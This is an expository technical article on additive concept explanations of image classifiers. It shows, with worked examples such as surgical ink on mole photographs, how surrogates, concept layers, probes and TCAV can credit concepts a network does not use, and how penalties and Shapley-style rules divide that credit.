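# Concept explanations that credit the wrong concepts, and training methods that correct them

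## What an additive concept explanation claims, and when its credit is wrong

An additive concept explanation breaks a neural network's output score into a sum of contributions from properties that people can name. A neural network is a program with many adjustable parameters, which are set during training by repeatedly correcting them on examples. An image classifier of this kind passes pixel values through a series of layers and outputs one score per class. Each layer turns a list of numbers into another list, its activations, and none of those numbers has a name. A dermatologist who gets a melanoma score of 2.0 from such a network cannot tell from the number alone whether the score depends on the colour of the mole or on the ruler next to it.

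Heatmaps colour the pixels that most affect a score, but this only partly explains the score. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* that a property like the overall brightness of an image can't be tied to a particular patch of pixels. Even when a heatmap highlights the right object, it doesn't show which property of the object matters.

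Concept methods work directly with concepts, which are properties that a person can name and recognise in an input, such as "has a yellow belly" in a photograph of a bird. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, also require that many inputs share the concept and that it bears directly on the task. Requiring relevance to the task is too narrow for checking a network for bias. Ink on the skin has no bearing on whether a mole is cancerous, but it should count as a concept because a network may use it anyway. The concept score is the number a detector gives for how strongly the concept is present in an input. The detector can be anything from a separate neural network to a person ticking yes or no.

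### The sum and its remainder

With concept scores c₁ to cₙ for one image, the additive form is

output score = w₁·c₁ + w₂·c₂ + … + wₙ·cₙ + b + remainder

where each w is a weight and b is a constant. The product of a concept's weight and its score is that concept's contribution. The remainder is whatever part of the network's score the concepts fail to reproduce.

In *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018) used this form to explain image classifiers. They explained the class score before the network converts it to a probability, so that the scores of other classes do not affect it. They also let the weights vary between images, since a network might rely mainly on the head to classify a standing bird and more on the wing to classify a flying one. Simpler versions give each concept the same weight in every image.

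In an example with invented numbers, a network gives a photograph of a mole a melanoma score of 2.00, and the explanation has four concepts. A blue-whitish veil and irregular streaks are signs of melanoma, a typical pigment network is a sign of a harmless mole, and the fourth concept is a surgeon's ink marking.

| Concept | Concept score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-whitish veil | 0.9 | 1.5 | +1.35 |
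| Irregular streaks | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.40 |
| Typical pigment network | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.20 |
| Surgical marking | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.60 |

The contributions come to 2.15. With a constant of −0.40 the explanation reaches 1.75, and the remainder is 0.25.

Read as a statement about the network, the last row implies a testable prediction that the score would drop by about 0.6, to 1.4, if the same mole were photographed without the ink. The attribution to the marking is faithful if the score drops this much and spurious if it stays at 2.0, however small the remainder. The sum of the contributions can't show which is true, because it would be the same with the marking at zero and the veil at 1.95.

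A contribution is also measured against a reference point, here a concept score of zero. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey related methods that divide a prediction among input features such as pixels. Two of their conclusions also apply to concept explanations. Every such method relies on assumptions, including the choice of reference point, and most compute associations, which amount to causal effects only under conditions that users rarely state and data rarely meet.

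### Surrogates, concept layers and sensitivity scores

Chen and colleagues' explainer is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates a finished network without altering it. They start with the network under study and a set of networks that already detect the concepts. Another network takes in the image and produces the weights, and training reduces the squared difference between the weighted sum and the original network's score. Training doesn't use the true labels, because the surrogate should copy the network's mistakes as well as its successes. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) classifies the method as a surrogate model for this reason. Chen and colleagues also found that, given many concepts, the explainer tends to credit only a handful of them, a fault they named bias-interpreting.

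How much a surrogate can reproduce depends heavily on the network. *ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) fitted a linear surrogate to a scene classifier, using 112 human-labelled attributes and a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. For indoor versus outdoor, six attributes (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) were enough to match 95.7% of the network's predictions. For 16 kinds of scene, the attributes matched only 46.2%. Part of that shortfall arose because the network was explained on a different image collection from the one it was trained on. Even a linear model with access to the network's own activations reached only 78.0% on the new collection. The rest of the shortfall comes from information that the network uses and the attribute list lacks. These percentages measure only fit, and a surrogate could match every prediction while crediting the wrong attributes.

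The alternative is to build the sum into the network. The usual starting point is the model in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which has the form f(g(x)), where g predicts the concepts from the input x and f computes the output from those predictions alone. Koh and colleagues trained it on knee x-rays with 10 clinical concepts and on bird photographs with 112 attributes. g and f can learn separately, each from the true concept labels. f can also learn from g's predictions once g is trained, or both can learn at once under a combined loss. The model is attractive because a user can intervene on its concept predictions. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that prediction and watch the arthritis grade change. Such an intervention shows what the predicted concept does inside the model. Koh and colleagues distinguish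 this from what the concept does in the world, since swelling may help a model predict arthritis without causing it.

A bottleneck is additive only if f is additive. Koh and colleagues' bird model ends in a single linear layer, so each species score is a weighted sum of concept scores. Their x-ray model ends in a small three-layer network, whose output does not split into one term per concept.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to add a linear concept layer to an existing network without relabelling its training data. On a skin-lesion task, a layer with eight concepts reached an AUROC of 0.947, against 0.963 for the original network. AUROC measures how well a score ranks malignant lesions above benign ones, and 1 is perfect. Adding a second predictor, which uses the full activations to fit what the concepts leave unexplained, raised the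 AUROC to 0.962. On an image task with 100 everyday classes, the concept layer had 52% accuracy, against 70% for the original network, and the second predictor again recovered most of the loss.

A linear concept layer has an advantage over a surrogate because its contributions are the model's own computation, so they don't have to be estimated. This holds only for the new model, whose final layer replaces the original model's, and only from the concept scores onward. If a score labelled "veil" also carries information about ink (concept leakage), the sum is still exact but the contribution is mislabelled.

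*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), another widely used method, but one that does not produce a sum. To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. For each zebra picture, the analyst computes the directional derivative, which measures how the zebra score changes as the activations move a tiny step along the CAV. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which this derivative is positive.

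Several concepts can therefore have a TCAV score of 1.0 at once, so a score of 0.8 for stripes does not limit the others to 0.2. Because only the sign of each derivative counts, a weak influence and a strong one can get the same score. Like additive explanations, though, TCAV depends on labelled examples, and its direction can reflect whatever accompanies the concept in them. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first. Their significance test repeats the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discards concepts whose scores are not consistently different from 0.5. This removes meaningless directions, but a direction that reliably mixes two concepts will pass.

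### A biased network and a wrong explanation

In all these designs, a concept can be present and get credit without driving the output. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, give the example of a classifier that labels every cardinal "has red plumage" but predicts the species from the crest. A reader who knows birds would see nothing wrong with that explanation. But when the credited concept looks suspicious, readers naturally blame the network, sometimes wrongly.

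Surgical markings illustrate both cases. Dermatologists often draw on the skin to mark a lesion for biopsy, so ink tends to appear near lesions they suspect are cancerous. Other objects get into the pictures in the same way. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) reports a rough count of a public skin-image collection, where some kind of measuring tool appeared in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones. A network that learns to raise its melanoma score for ink has learned a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

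At least one network on the market had done this. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma classifier with European approval as a medical device. Researchers photographed the same 130 lesions, 107 benign and 23 malignant, before and after drawing on the skin with a surgical marker. The network correctly classified 84.1% of the benign lesions as benign on unmarked skin but only 45.8% on marked skin, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. Because the lesions were the same, the ink must have caused the difference. An additive explanation of this network ought to give the marking a sizeable positive contribution, which would correctly describe a fault in the network.

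Now suppose a different network learned from pictures in which ink was equally common on benign and malignant lesions, and adding ink does not change its score. An auditor explains it using pictures from a clinic where surgeons mark nearly every melanoma and hardly any harmless moles. In those pictures, ink and high scores occur together because both are associated with melanoma. An explainer fitted to them can credit the ink, and the error is then in the explanation rather than the network. Janizek and colleagues describe the same problem with chest x-rays. In their example, a hospital's corner marker accompanies pneumonia in the auditor's images, so a purely correlational audit makes the marker look important to a network that does not use it.

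Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, produced this error in a controlled experiment. They trained a skin-cancer network on images that never contained a certain artefact, a synthetic microscope lens, then pasted the lens into some of the images used for the audit, mostly those showing melanoma. As the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the importance that a linear probe (a classifier that predicts the concept from the network's activations) gave to the lens rose to as much as 12% of the total across all concepts and classes. Two CAV-based scores stayed high throughout and drifted without pattern. The network could not have learned to treat the lens as a sign of melanoma. A network can still react to an object it has never seen, but that reaction would not depend on which images the auditor chose, so it would not explain the rise in the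 probe's score. The experiment covers methods that score one concept at a time. An additive explainer weighs its concepts together, which helps if the list includes what the network uses.

A network can also use a concept on some inputs and not on others. Janizek and colleagues added blue and purple dots to pictures of skin and showed the pictures to OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images. On dark skin, the dots raised the predicted probability of malignancy whether or not the prompt included worked examples. On light skin, they raised it only when the prompt included no worked examples. A single weight for "marking", averaged over all these cases, would be roughly right for some patients and wrong for others.

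Whether an explanation makes medical sense is a poor guide to which case one is facing. In a linear concept layer built for *SkinCon* (2023), a collection of skin images with expert concept labels, ulcers, visible small blood vessels and black colour raised the malignancy score, and scars lowered it. Most of this agrees with clinical knowledge, although skin cancers do recur near old scars. The agreement is reassuring about the model, but it is no evidence that the credit is faithful. A dermatologist would find a faithful account of the marketed melanoma network absurd and would be impressed by an unfaithful one that credited only veils and streaks.

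The two faults need opposite repairs. Retraining a sound network to ignore a marking it never used wastes effort and may reduce accuracy. If the network really is biased, adjusting the explainer until the marking's contribution disappears is worse, because it removes the only visible sign of the false alarms without stopping them.

### The order of work

Building an additive concept explanation starts with choosing the concepts and the probe dataset, the labelled examples on which to measure them, because both limit what any later fit can find. The next steps are to fit the explanation and test it, either with planted artefacts whose correct attribution is known or by changing a concept and checking whether the score moves as its contribution predicts. Choosing a training remedy makes sense only after testing. If a surrogate divides the credit badly, the surrogate needs retraining and the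 network can stay as it is. If concept scores carry more information than their names suggest, the concept predictors need correcting. If a concept layer credits concepts that do not drive its output, the layer needs constraints. If the network really does raise its melanoma score for ink, it needs further training to remove that response.

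## How a close fit can credit concepts the network does not use

An additive explainer learns from data in which concepts occur together, and it is trained only to keep the remainder small. It can therefore credit a concept the network ignores, even with correct software and unlimited data. A short calculation with two concepts shows how this happens.

Suppose a network's melanoma score is exactly 2a, where a is the strength of the blue-whitish veil on a mole. A second concept, b, is the strength of surgical ink, which has no effect on the score. Both concepts are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of 1 in the probe dataset. Surgeons mark the moles that look worst, so a and b have a correlation of 0.9, which on this scale is also the average of a·b. The score 2a has a variance of 4.

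The surrogate's weights are fitted by least squares, which minimizes the average squared remainder. At that minimum, the remainder is uncorrelated with every listed concept, because if it were correlated with one, a small change to that concept's weight would reduce the average further. The least-squares weights below all follow from this condition.

### When the list omits the concept in use

If the auditor lists ink but not the veil, the surrogate is w·b and the remainder is 2a − w·b. Multiplying the remainder by b and averaging gives 2 × 0.9 − w × 1. This average must be zero, so w = 1.8. The surrogate's variance is then 1.8² = 3.24, or 81% of the score's variance.

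An auditor who sees these numbers would probably conclude, wrongly, that ink drives the score. Drawing on a mole until b rises by 1 does not change the score, though the explanation predicts a rise of 1.8. The weight correctly describes how much higher the score tends to be among moles with more ink, but that pattern comes from the clinic's photographs, not from the network using ink. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example with street scenes, where cars and bicycles often appear together. Removing the cars from the pictures would barely change a good classifier's "bicycle" score, but many explanation methods would still name cars as a reason for it.

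A missing concept can also lead to very large weights. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, analyse a score that depends on one property, u, when both listed concepts consist almost entirely of an unrelated property, v. Suppose, for illustration, that the first concept score is 0.02u + 0.98v and the second is 0.01u + 0.99v. Then 99 times the first minus 98 times the second is exactly u, because the v parts cancel and the u parts leave 1.98 − 0.98 = 1. The fit is perfect, but the explanation gives weights of 99 and −98 to two concepts that have almost nothing to do with the score. An auditor can look for this symptom, since large weights with opposite signs on two similar concepts are suspicious, whereas a weight of 1.8 on ink looks ordinary.

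### When the detector is noisy

Adding the veil to the list solves the problem if its detector is exact. Least squares then gives the veil a weight of 2 and ink a weight of 0, with no remainder. Real detectors make mistakes, so suppose this one reports m = a + noise, where the noise has a variance of 0.25 and is unrelated to a, b and the score. The variance of m is 1.25, and its average product with b is still 0.9. The remainder must be uncorrelated with both m and b, which gives two equations:

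1.25·w_m + 0.9·w_b = 2

0.9·w_m + 1·w_b = 1.8

From the second equation, w_b = 1.8 − 0.9·w_m. Substituting this into the first gives 0.44·w_m = 0.38, so the veil's weight, w_m, is 0.864 and ink's weight, w_b, is 1.023. The explained variance is the sum of each weight times its concept's average product with the score, which is 0.864 × 2 + 1.023 × 1.8 = 3.57, or 89% of 4.

Ink now gets more credit than the veil, even though the list includes the right concept. The veil's detector is unreliable, and the presence of ink gives further information about the veil's actual strength, so least squares uses both the detector's reading and the presence of ink. The explanation predicts that raising b by 1 adds 1.02 to the score, but it adds nothing. It also predicts that raising a by 1 adds 0.86, but it adds 2.

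Comparing fits would not reveal the error. The noisy veil detector explains 80% of the variance by itself. Adding ink improves the fit by nine percentage points, so a procedure that keeps any concept that improves the fit will keep ink. Testing on new photographs from the same clinic gives the same result, because ink accompanies the veil there too. In a probe dataset where a and b are uncorrelated, the 0.9s and the 1.8 in the equations become 0. The veil then gets 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 and ink gets 0. This explanation correctly gives ink no credit, but it fits worse than the earlier one, accounting for only 80% of the variance.

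For a correlation r and a noise variance s, the weight on ink is

w_b = 2rs / (1 + s − r²)

Ink gets no weight if either r or s is zero. At a correlation of 0.9, it gets more weight than the veil once s exceeds about 0.21. The detector in this example is not especially bad. Its reliability, the share of a measurement's variance that comes from the thing measured, is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. Psychologists conventionally accept that level for a questionnaire scale, according to *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016).

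Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate the problem with simulated records of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. Both rise in hot weather, and their correlation is 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces it to −0.02, but controlling for people's own ratings of the heat, which have a reliability of 0.4, reduces it only to 0.33. Controlling for the ratings produced a spurious link in 92% of 10,000 repetitions. More data make such findings more common, because a larger sample increases the analyst's confidence in the misplaced association without reducing it. Likewise, a larger probe dataset would not remove the weight of 1.02 on ink, because least squares converges to that value as the number of photographs grows.

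Why two concepts are correlated makes no difference to this arithmetic. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* notes that the correlations among three variables can be identical whether one of them is a common cause, a step on the causal path or simply a correlated predictor.

An auditor who knows the noise variance can correct for it. Subtracting 0.25 from the 1.25 in the first equation restores weights of 2 and 0. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the measurement error along with the weights. But the correction assumes that the detector's errors are unrelated to ink, and a marker line drawn across the lesion could easily make that assumption false.

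Piratla and colleagues instead penalise the weights of concepts with uncertain scores. This works well when the irrelevant concepts are the noisy ones, as in their example with u and v. In the veil example, the noisy concept is the one the network uses, so the penalty would move credit away from it. Adding a penalty of 0.25 to the veil alone raises the 1.25 to 1.50 and ink's weight from 1.02 to 1.30.

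### Near-duplicates and long lists

Even with exact detectors, a wrong explanation can fit almost as well as the right one when the concepts are strongly correlated. An explanation with weights (1, 1) instead of the true (2, 0) splits the credit equally between veil and ink. Its error is a − b, which at a correlation of 0.9 has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, so the false explanation still accounts for 95% of the score's variance. At a correlation of 0.99, it accounts for 99.5%. In a small probe dataset, a little noise or a slightly curved relationship between the veil and the score could easily outweigh the remaining difference of half a percentage point.

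Long concept lists create a related problem because each irrelevant concept could look important by chance. Piratla and colleagues prove, for a simple linear model, that the probability that least squares ranks the one relevant concept first falls exponentially with the number of irrelevant concepts. Suppose each irrelevant concept independently has a 2% chance of getting a larger weight than the relevant one. With 50 irrelevant concepts, the relevant one comes first only 36% of the time (0.98^50).

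Leaving out a concept the network uses therefore causes errors, and so does listing every concept that might matter. A longer list helps only to the extent that its detectors are accurate and the probe dataset separates the concepts.

### When every image has its own weights

The surrogates above use one weight per concept for all images. In the explainer by Chen and colleagues, a second network computes new weights for each image, which removes most of the constraints on the explanation.

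Take an image with an output score of 3 and two concept scores, 0.5 and 0.6, and leave out the constant. The weights must satisfy 0.5·w₁ + 0.6·w₂ = 3, which is one equation with two unknowns. Three of its infinitely many solutions are:

| Weights | Contribution of concept 1 | Contribution of concept 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 3.0 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 5) | 0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| (3, 2.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

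The remainder is zero in each row, so fit alone gives no reason to prefer any of them. If the weights had to stay the same across images, a second image with concept scores of 0.8 and 0.2 would rule out at least two of the rows, because they predict different output scores of 4.8, 1.0 and 2.9. But if the weights can change, the explainer can choose a new pair for the second image and fit it just as closely.

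In the extreme case, a close fit doesn't depend on the concepts at all. For example, the concept "is a photograph" would be useless if it had a score of 1 for every image. A weight network flexible enough to work out the output score could still assign that score as the concept's weight and give every other concept a weight of zero. Chen and colleagues chose the weights in their animal experiments with a 152-layer network whose input was the feature map from the last convolutional layer of the classifier under study, so it had the information needed to recompute the score. Training doesn't have to reach such an extreme solution, but a small remainder doesn't show that it has avoided one.

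Chen and colleagues call the problem ill-defined and compare it to overfitting. Their results show that an explainer's accuracy is a poor measure of how well it divides credit among concepts. They trained one explainer for fit alone and another with an additional loss that, early in training, pulls the weights towards rough estimates of the classifier's sensitivities. Across four dog classifiers, the two explainers' accuracies differed by at most 1.8 percentage points. To estimate the true contribution of each body part, they switched off the filters that respond to it and recorded the drop in the score. For the eyes, the explainer trained only for fit missed this estimate by 39.9% of the average score, compared with 18.1% for the other explainer.

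### How ridge, lasso and Shapley sharing divide the credit

An auditor might hope to take the credit away from ink by using an established statistical method for correlated predictors. One such method, ridge regression, adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. The penalty is smaller for two moderate weights than for a large one and a zero, so it draws the weights of correlated concepts together. *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* describes the limiting case, in which k identical predictors each get 1/k of the weight that one would get alone.

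The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights instead, which can push some of them to exactly zero. It tends to keep one variable from a correlated group and ignore the rest, which Zou lists as a limitation in a talk on regression penalties. Because the lasso selects variables by how well they predict, it can favour ink. The noisy veil detector has a correlation of 0.89 with the score and ink has one of 0.90, so with both concepts on the same scale, a lasso strict enough to keep only one of them keeps ink. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) introduced the elastic net, which combines the two penalties and tends to keep or drop correlated variables together, so if it keeps the veil, it is likely to keep ink too.

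Shapley sharing comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. It adds the concepts one at a time, records how much each improves the explained variance, and averages over all possible orders. With an exact veil detector, the veil explains 100% when it comes first, and ink then adds nothing. When ink comes first, it explains 81%, and the veil adds the remaining 19%. The averages are 59.5% for the veil and 40.5% for ink. When a score depends on only one of two correlated inputs, the unused input always gets half the squared correlation. Cho and Joseph (2026) show this for normally distributed inputs in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*. In *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, Iooss and Prieur (2017) favour these shares because they are never negative and add up to one, which makes them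 easy to rank, but neither property prevents an unused input from getting credit.

Proportional marginal effects were designed to fix this. With two concepts, the rule divides credit in proportion to how much explained variance is lost when each is dropped. Cho and Joseph illustrate it with a function that adds two main inputs and 0.001 times a third, which has a correlation of 0.9 with one of the main inputs. Shapley sharing gives the third input about 20% of the credit, while proportional marginal effects give it 0.00005%.

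The table shows the results of all these rules for the veil and the ink. Ridge and the lasso both minimise the average squared remainder plus a penalty, which is 0.25 times the sum of the squared weights for ridge and 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights for the lasso.

| Rule | Exact detector: veil | Exact detector: ink | Noisy detector: veil | Noisy detector: ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (weight) | 2.00 | 0 | 0.86 | 1.02 |
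| Ridge (weight) | 1.17 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Lasso (weight) | 1.75 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Shapley (share of explained variance) | 59.5% | 40.5% | 49% | 51% |
| Proportional marginal effects (share) | 100% | 0% | 47% | 53% |

With an exact detector, three of the five rules correctly give ink no credit. With the noisy detector, every rule gives ink more credit than it gives the veil. Proportional marginal effects change the most, because dropping ink now lowers explained variance by 9.2 percentage points, while dropping the veil lowers it by only 8.2. Cho and Joseph extend this rule to data with noise in the output, but their method still treats the inputs as exact, and concept scores are rarely exact. Ridge would still help in the earlier example, where its penalty would drastically shrink the weights of 99 and −98.

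Shapley values can also explain a single prediction, but the result then depends on how the method fills in features it has not yet added. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the example of a function that returns its first input, x₁, and ignores its second, x₂. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal in the data. Suppose both are 1. Conditional Shapley values fill in missing features with values that fit the known ones, so adding x₂ first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Adding it second changes nothing, so its average credit is 0.25, the same as for x₁. Marginal Shapley values fill in missing features without regard to the known ones, so adding x₂ never changes the expected output, and x₁ gets the full 0.5.

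Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal version is right for explaining an algorithm, because it corresponds to setting an input by hand. Sarpong and Commey report an objection from other researchers that it tests models on combinations that never occur, such as an unmarked mole with a strong veil, which a surgeon would always mark. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes a linear model trained without body mass index. The conditional version still gave the index some credit because it is correlated with inputs such as waist circumference. That credit would misrepresent the model's formula, but it could help an auditor check whether a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive attribute that its designers left out.

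Switching to the marginal version is not enough to fix concept explanations, however. Janzing and colleagues' argument applies to the inputs of the function being explained, which for an image classifier are pixels. Concept scores are inputs only to the surrogate. Marginal Shapley values would accurately reflect the surrogate's weight of 1.02 for ink, but that weight may not reflect how the classifier uses ink.

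No rule that uses only concept scores and output scores can solve the problem completely. If the ink and the veil were equally strong in every photograph, then 2a, 2b and a + b would give the same score for every mole. Cho and Joseph note that when inputs are perfectly correlated, the data do not determine which inputs appear in the formula. An auditor would need photographs in which the ink and the veil differ in strength, or a way of changing one without the other.

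### Readable from a layer or used by the network

An auditor can train a linear probe to predict ink from a layer's activations, but high accuracy shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a layer can hold information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. In the simplest case, a layer has two units, one equal to a and the other equal to b, and the next layer computes 2 times the first plus 0 times the second. A probe can predict ink perfectly from this layer, even though the score does not depend on ink.

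A probe can predict ink even if the layer has no unit for it. If the layer holds only a, and the two concepts follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9, a probe that predicts "more ink than average" whenever the veil is stronger than average will be right 86% of the time. Leftover information or a correlation with another concept can therefore make a concept readable when the network doesn't use it.

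Rane and colleagues found leftover information of this kind in the skin-cancer network whose training images contained no microscope lens. Their method splits the variance of each layer's activations among the concepts. It detected the lens in the early layers, as expected for a plainly visible object, but the signal had faded by the last few layers. In a network trained to use the lens as a sign of melanoma, the signal stayed strong through to the output. A probe on an early layer alone could have found the lens in both networks.

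Information can also reach the final layer without deciding the output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which a language model chose a wrong answer from about 50 candidates. In one setting, a linear probe on the final layer identified the correct answer in 73.9% of these cases, about 37 times the rate of guessing. The model may still have used the information to raise the correct answer's score, but not enough to change its choice. The probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model did this or didn't use the information at all.

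Concept activation vectors have the same weakness, because they are also directions that separate labelled examples. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports that the vectors for "beard" and "necktie" in a collection of celebrity photographs point in similar directions, since both concepts appear mostly in pictures of men. If beards raise a network's score, a small step along the necktie vector will raise it too. Goyal and colleagues saw a similar effect in a network trained to tell horizontal coloured bars from vertical ones. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar did not change its prediction, but TCAV still gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. When the colours were evenly balanced in the training data, the score was zero.

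*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) likewise treats probe accuracy only as a measure of what can be read from a layer. Showing that the network uses a concept requires an intervention, such as changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes. But if that direction mixes ink with veil, the intervention changes both, so a change in the score can't be credited to the ink.

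## Choosing the concepts and the data they are measured on

Before fitting an explainer, an auditor has to decide which concepts to list, how to detect them, and which images to measure them on. Each decision can move credit from one concept to another even though the network stays the same.

### One network, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one network twice. It was an 18-layer classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. As probe datasets they used two public collections with labelled objects and parts: ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. On each, they fitted a linear model that predicts the network's output from the human concept labels, with a lasso penalty to keep the explanation short. These were the concepts with the largest weights for three of the scenes:

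| Scene | Measured on ADE20k | Measured on Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The explanation for cornfield probably includes dog because of the photographs used. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. The supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023) also reports that Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little else of the room, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

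Other methods were just as unstable. NetDissect, which labels single neurons with the concept they respond to most, gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels on the two collections. It labeled one neuron "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal. For 32 common concepts, the CAVs from the two collections had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet each vector detected its concept well in its own collection, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88. Many directions can separate the same examples, so the low similarity doesn't prove that either vector is wrong, but a sensitivity score computed along one may not hold for the other.

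The supplement also describes a test of how well a probe dataset suits a network. The auditor retrains only the network's last layer on the probe images to imitate the network's original predictions. The retrained layer matched 63.7% of those predictions on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20k, compared with 89.3% for a bird classifier on test photographs from its own dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat these percentages as upper bounds on the share of predictions a concept explanation can reproduce. The test needs no concept labels, so an auditor can run it before paying for any.

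### Concepts that are harder to detect than the class

An explanation that credits "toilet" and "shower" for the class "bathroom" suggests that the network recognises toilets and showers first and infers the room from them. That would be odd if toilets were harder to recognise than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear detectors for the concepts on features from another 18-layer network and measured their average precision, a ranking score, adjusted for how common each concept is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. It was 2.3% for bird attributes and 65.9% for bird species.

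They then looked at ten randomly chosen scenes and, for each, the five concepts that an existing additive method credited most. For every scene, at least one of these concepts was harder to detect than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five of its concepts, which ranged from toilet at 39.9% to screen door at 9.6%.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. Difficulty in learning a concept is a useful warning sign, because a poor detector shifts credit to correlated concepts, as it did from the veil to ink. But deleting every hard concept is risky. Some detectors learned from as few as 11 positive examples, so a low score may reflect scarce labels more than anything about the network. The network may also be using the hard concept. In the mole example, dropping the veil because its detector is noisy would raise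 ink's weight from 1.02 to 1.8. The right fix would be to improve the veil detector.

### How many concepts a reader can use

The often-quoted limit of 32 concepts comes from the same work. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Most saw photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the concepts they could see in each photograph. The interface turned the ticks into explanation scores for four scene classes, and the researchers checked whether the class with the highest score was the one the network had chosen. Another group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts, and used them to guess the network's choice.

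| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Network's class identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

People took more time with longer lists and overlooked more of the concepts, but they identified the network's class about equally often. The evidence for a limit of 32 concepts comes mainly from a second task, in which participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts after seeing how accurate each was. In total, 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. No participant worked with 64 concepts in the first task, so the study doesn't show that performance drops sharply beyond 32. The participants also knew little about machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that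 developers looking for faults might tolerate longer lists.

The limit is on how many concepts a person can read, so an auditor can fit 200 concepts and display only the ten largest contributions, provided the display also gives the sum of the other 190.

### Giving uncertain concepts less weight

Piratla and colleagues tried to make explanations less sensitive to both the concept list and the probe data. Their method, Uncertainty-Aware Concept Explanations (U-ACE), estimates how reliable each concept score is and shrinks the weights of unreliable ones. It needs no concept labels because it uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to turn pictures and phrases into vectors that can be compared.

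For each image and concept, U-ACE starts with cos θ, the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and for the concept's name. To check whether the network under study carries the same information, it searches the network's last layer for the direction whose scores across the probe dataset best match CLIP's. The cosine similarity between the two lists of scores, cos α, is 1 for a perfect match.

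U-ACE treats α as a possible error in the angle θ, so the concept score should lie between cos(θ + α) and cos(θ − α). The midpoint of that range is cos θ · cos α, and each end is sin θ · sin α away from it. Suppose cos θ is 0.25 for two concepts. If the network's layer matches CLIP well on the first concept (cos α = 0.9), that concept's score is 0.23 ± 0.42. If the match is poor on the second (cos α = 0.3), the second concept's score is 0.08 ± 0.92.

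Averaging the error over all probe images gives one number per concept, εₖ. The weights then minimise

β · (sum of squared remainders) + (1/λ) · (sum of εₖ²·wₖ²)

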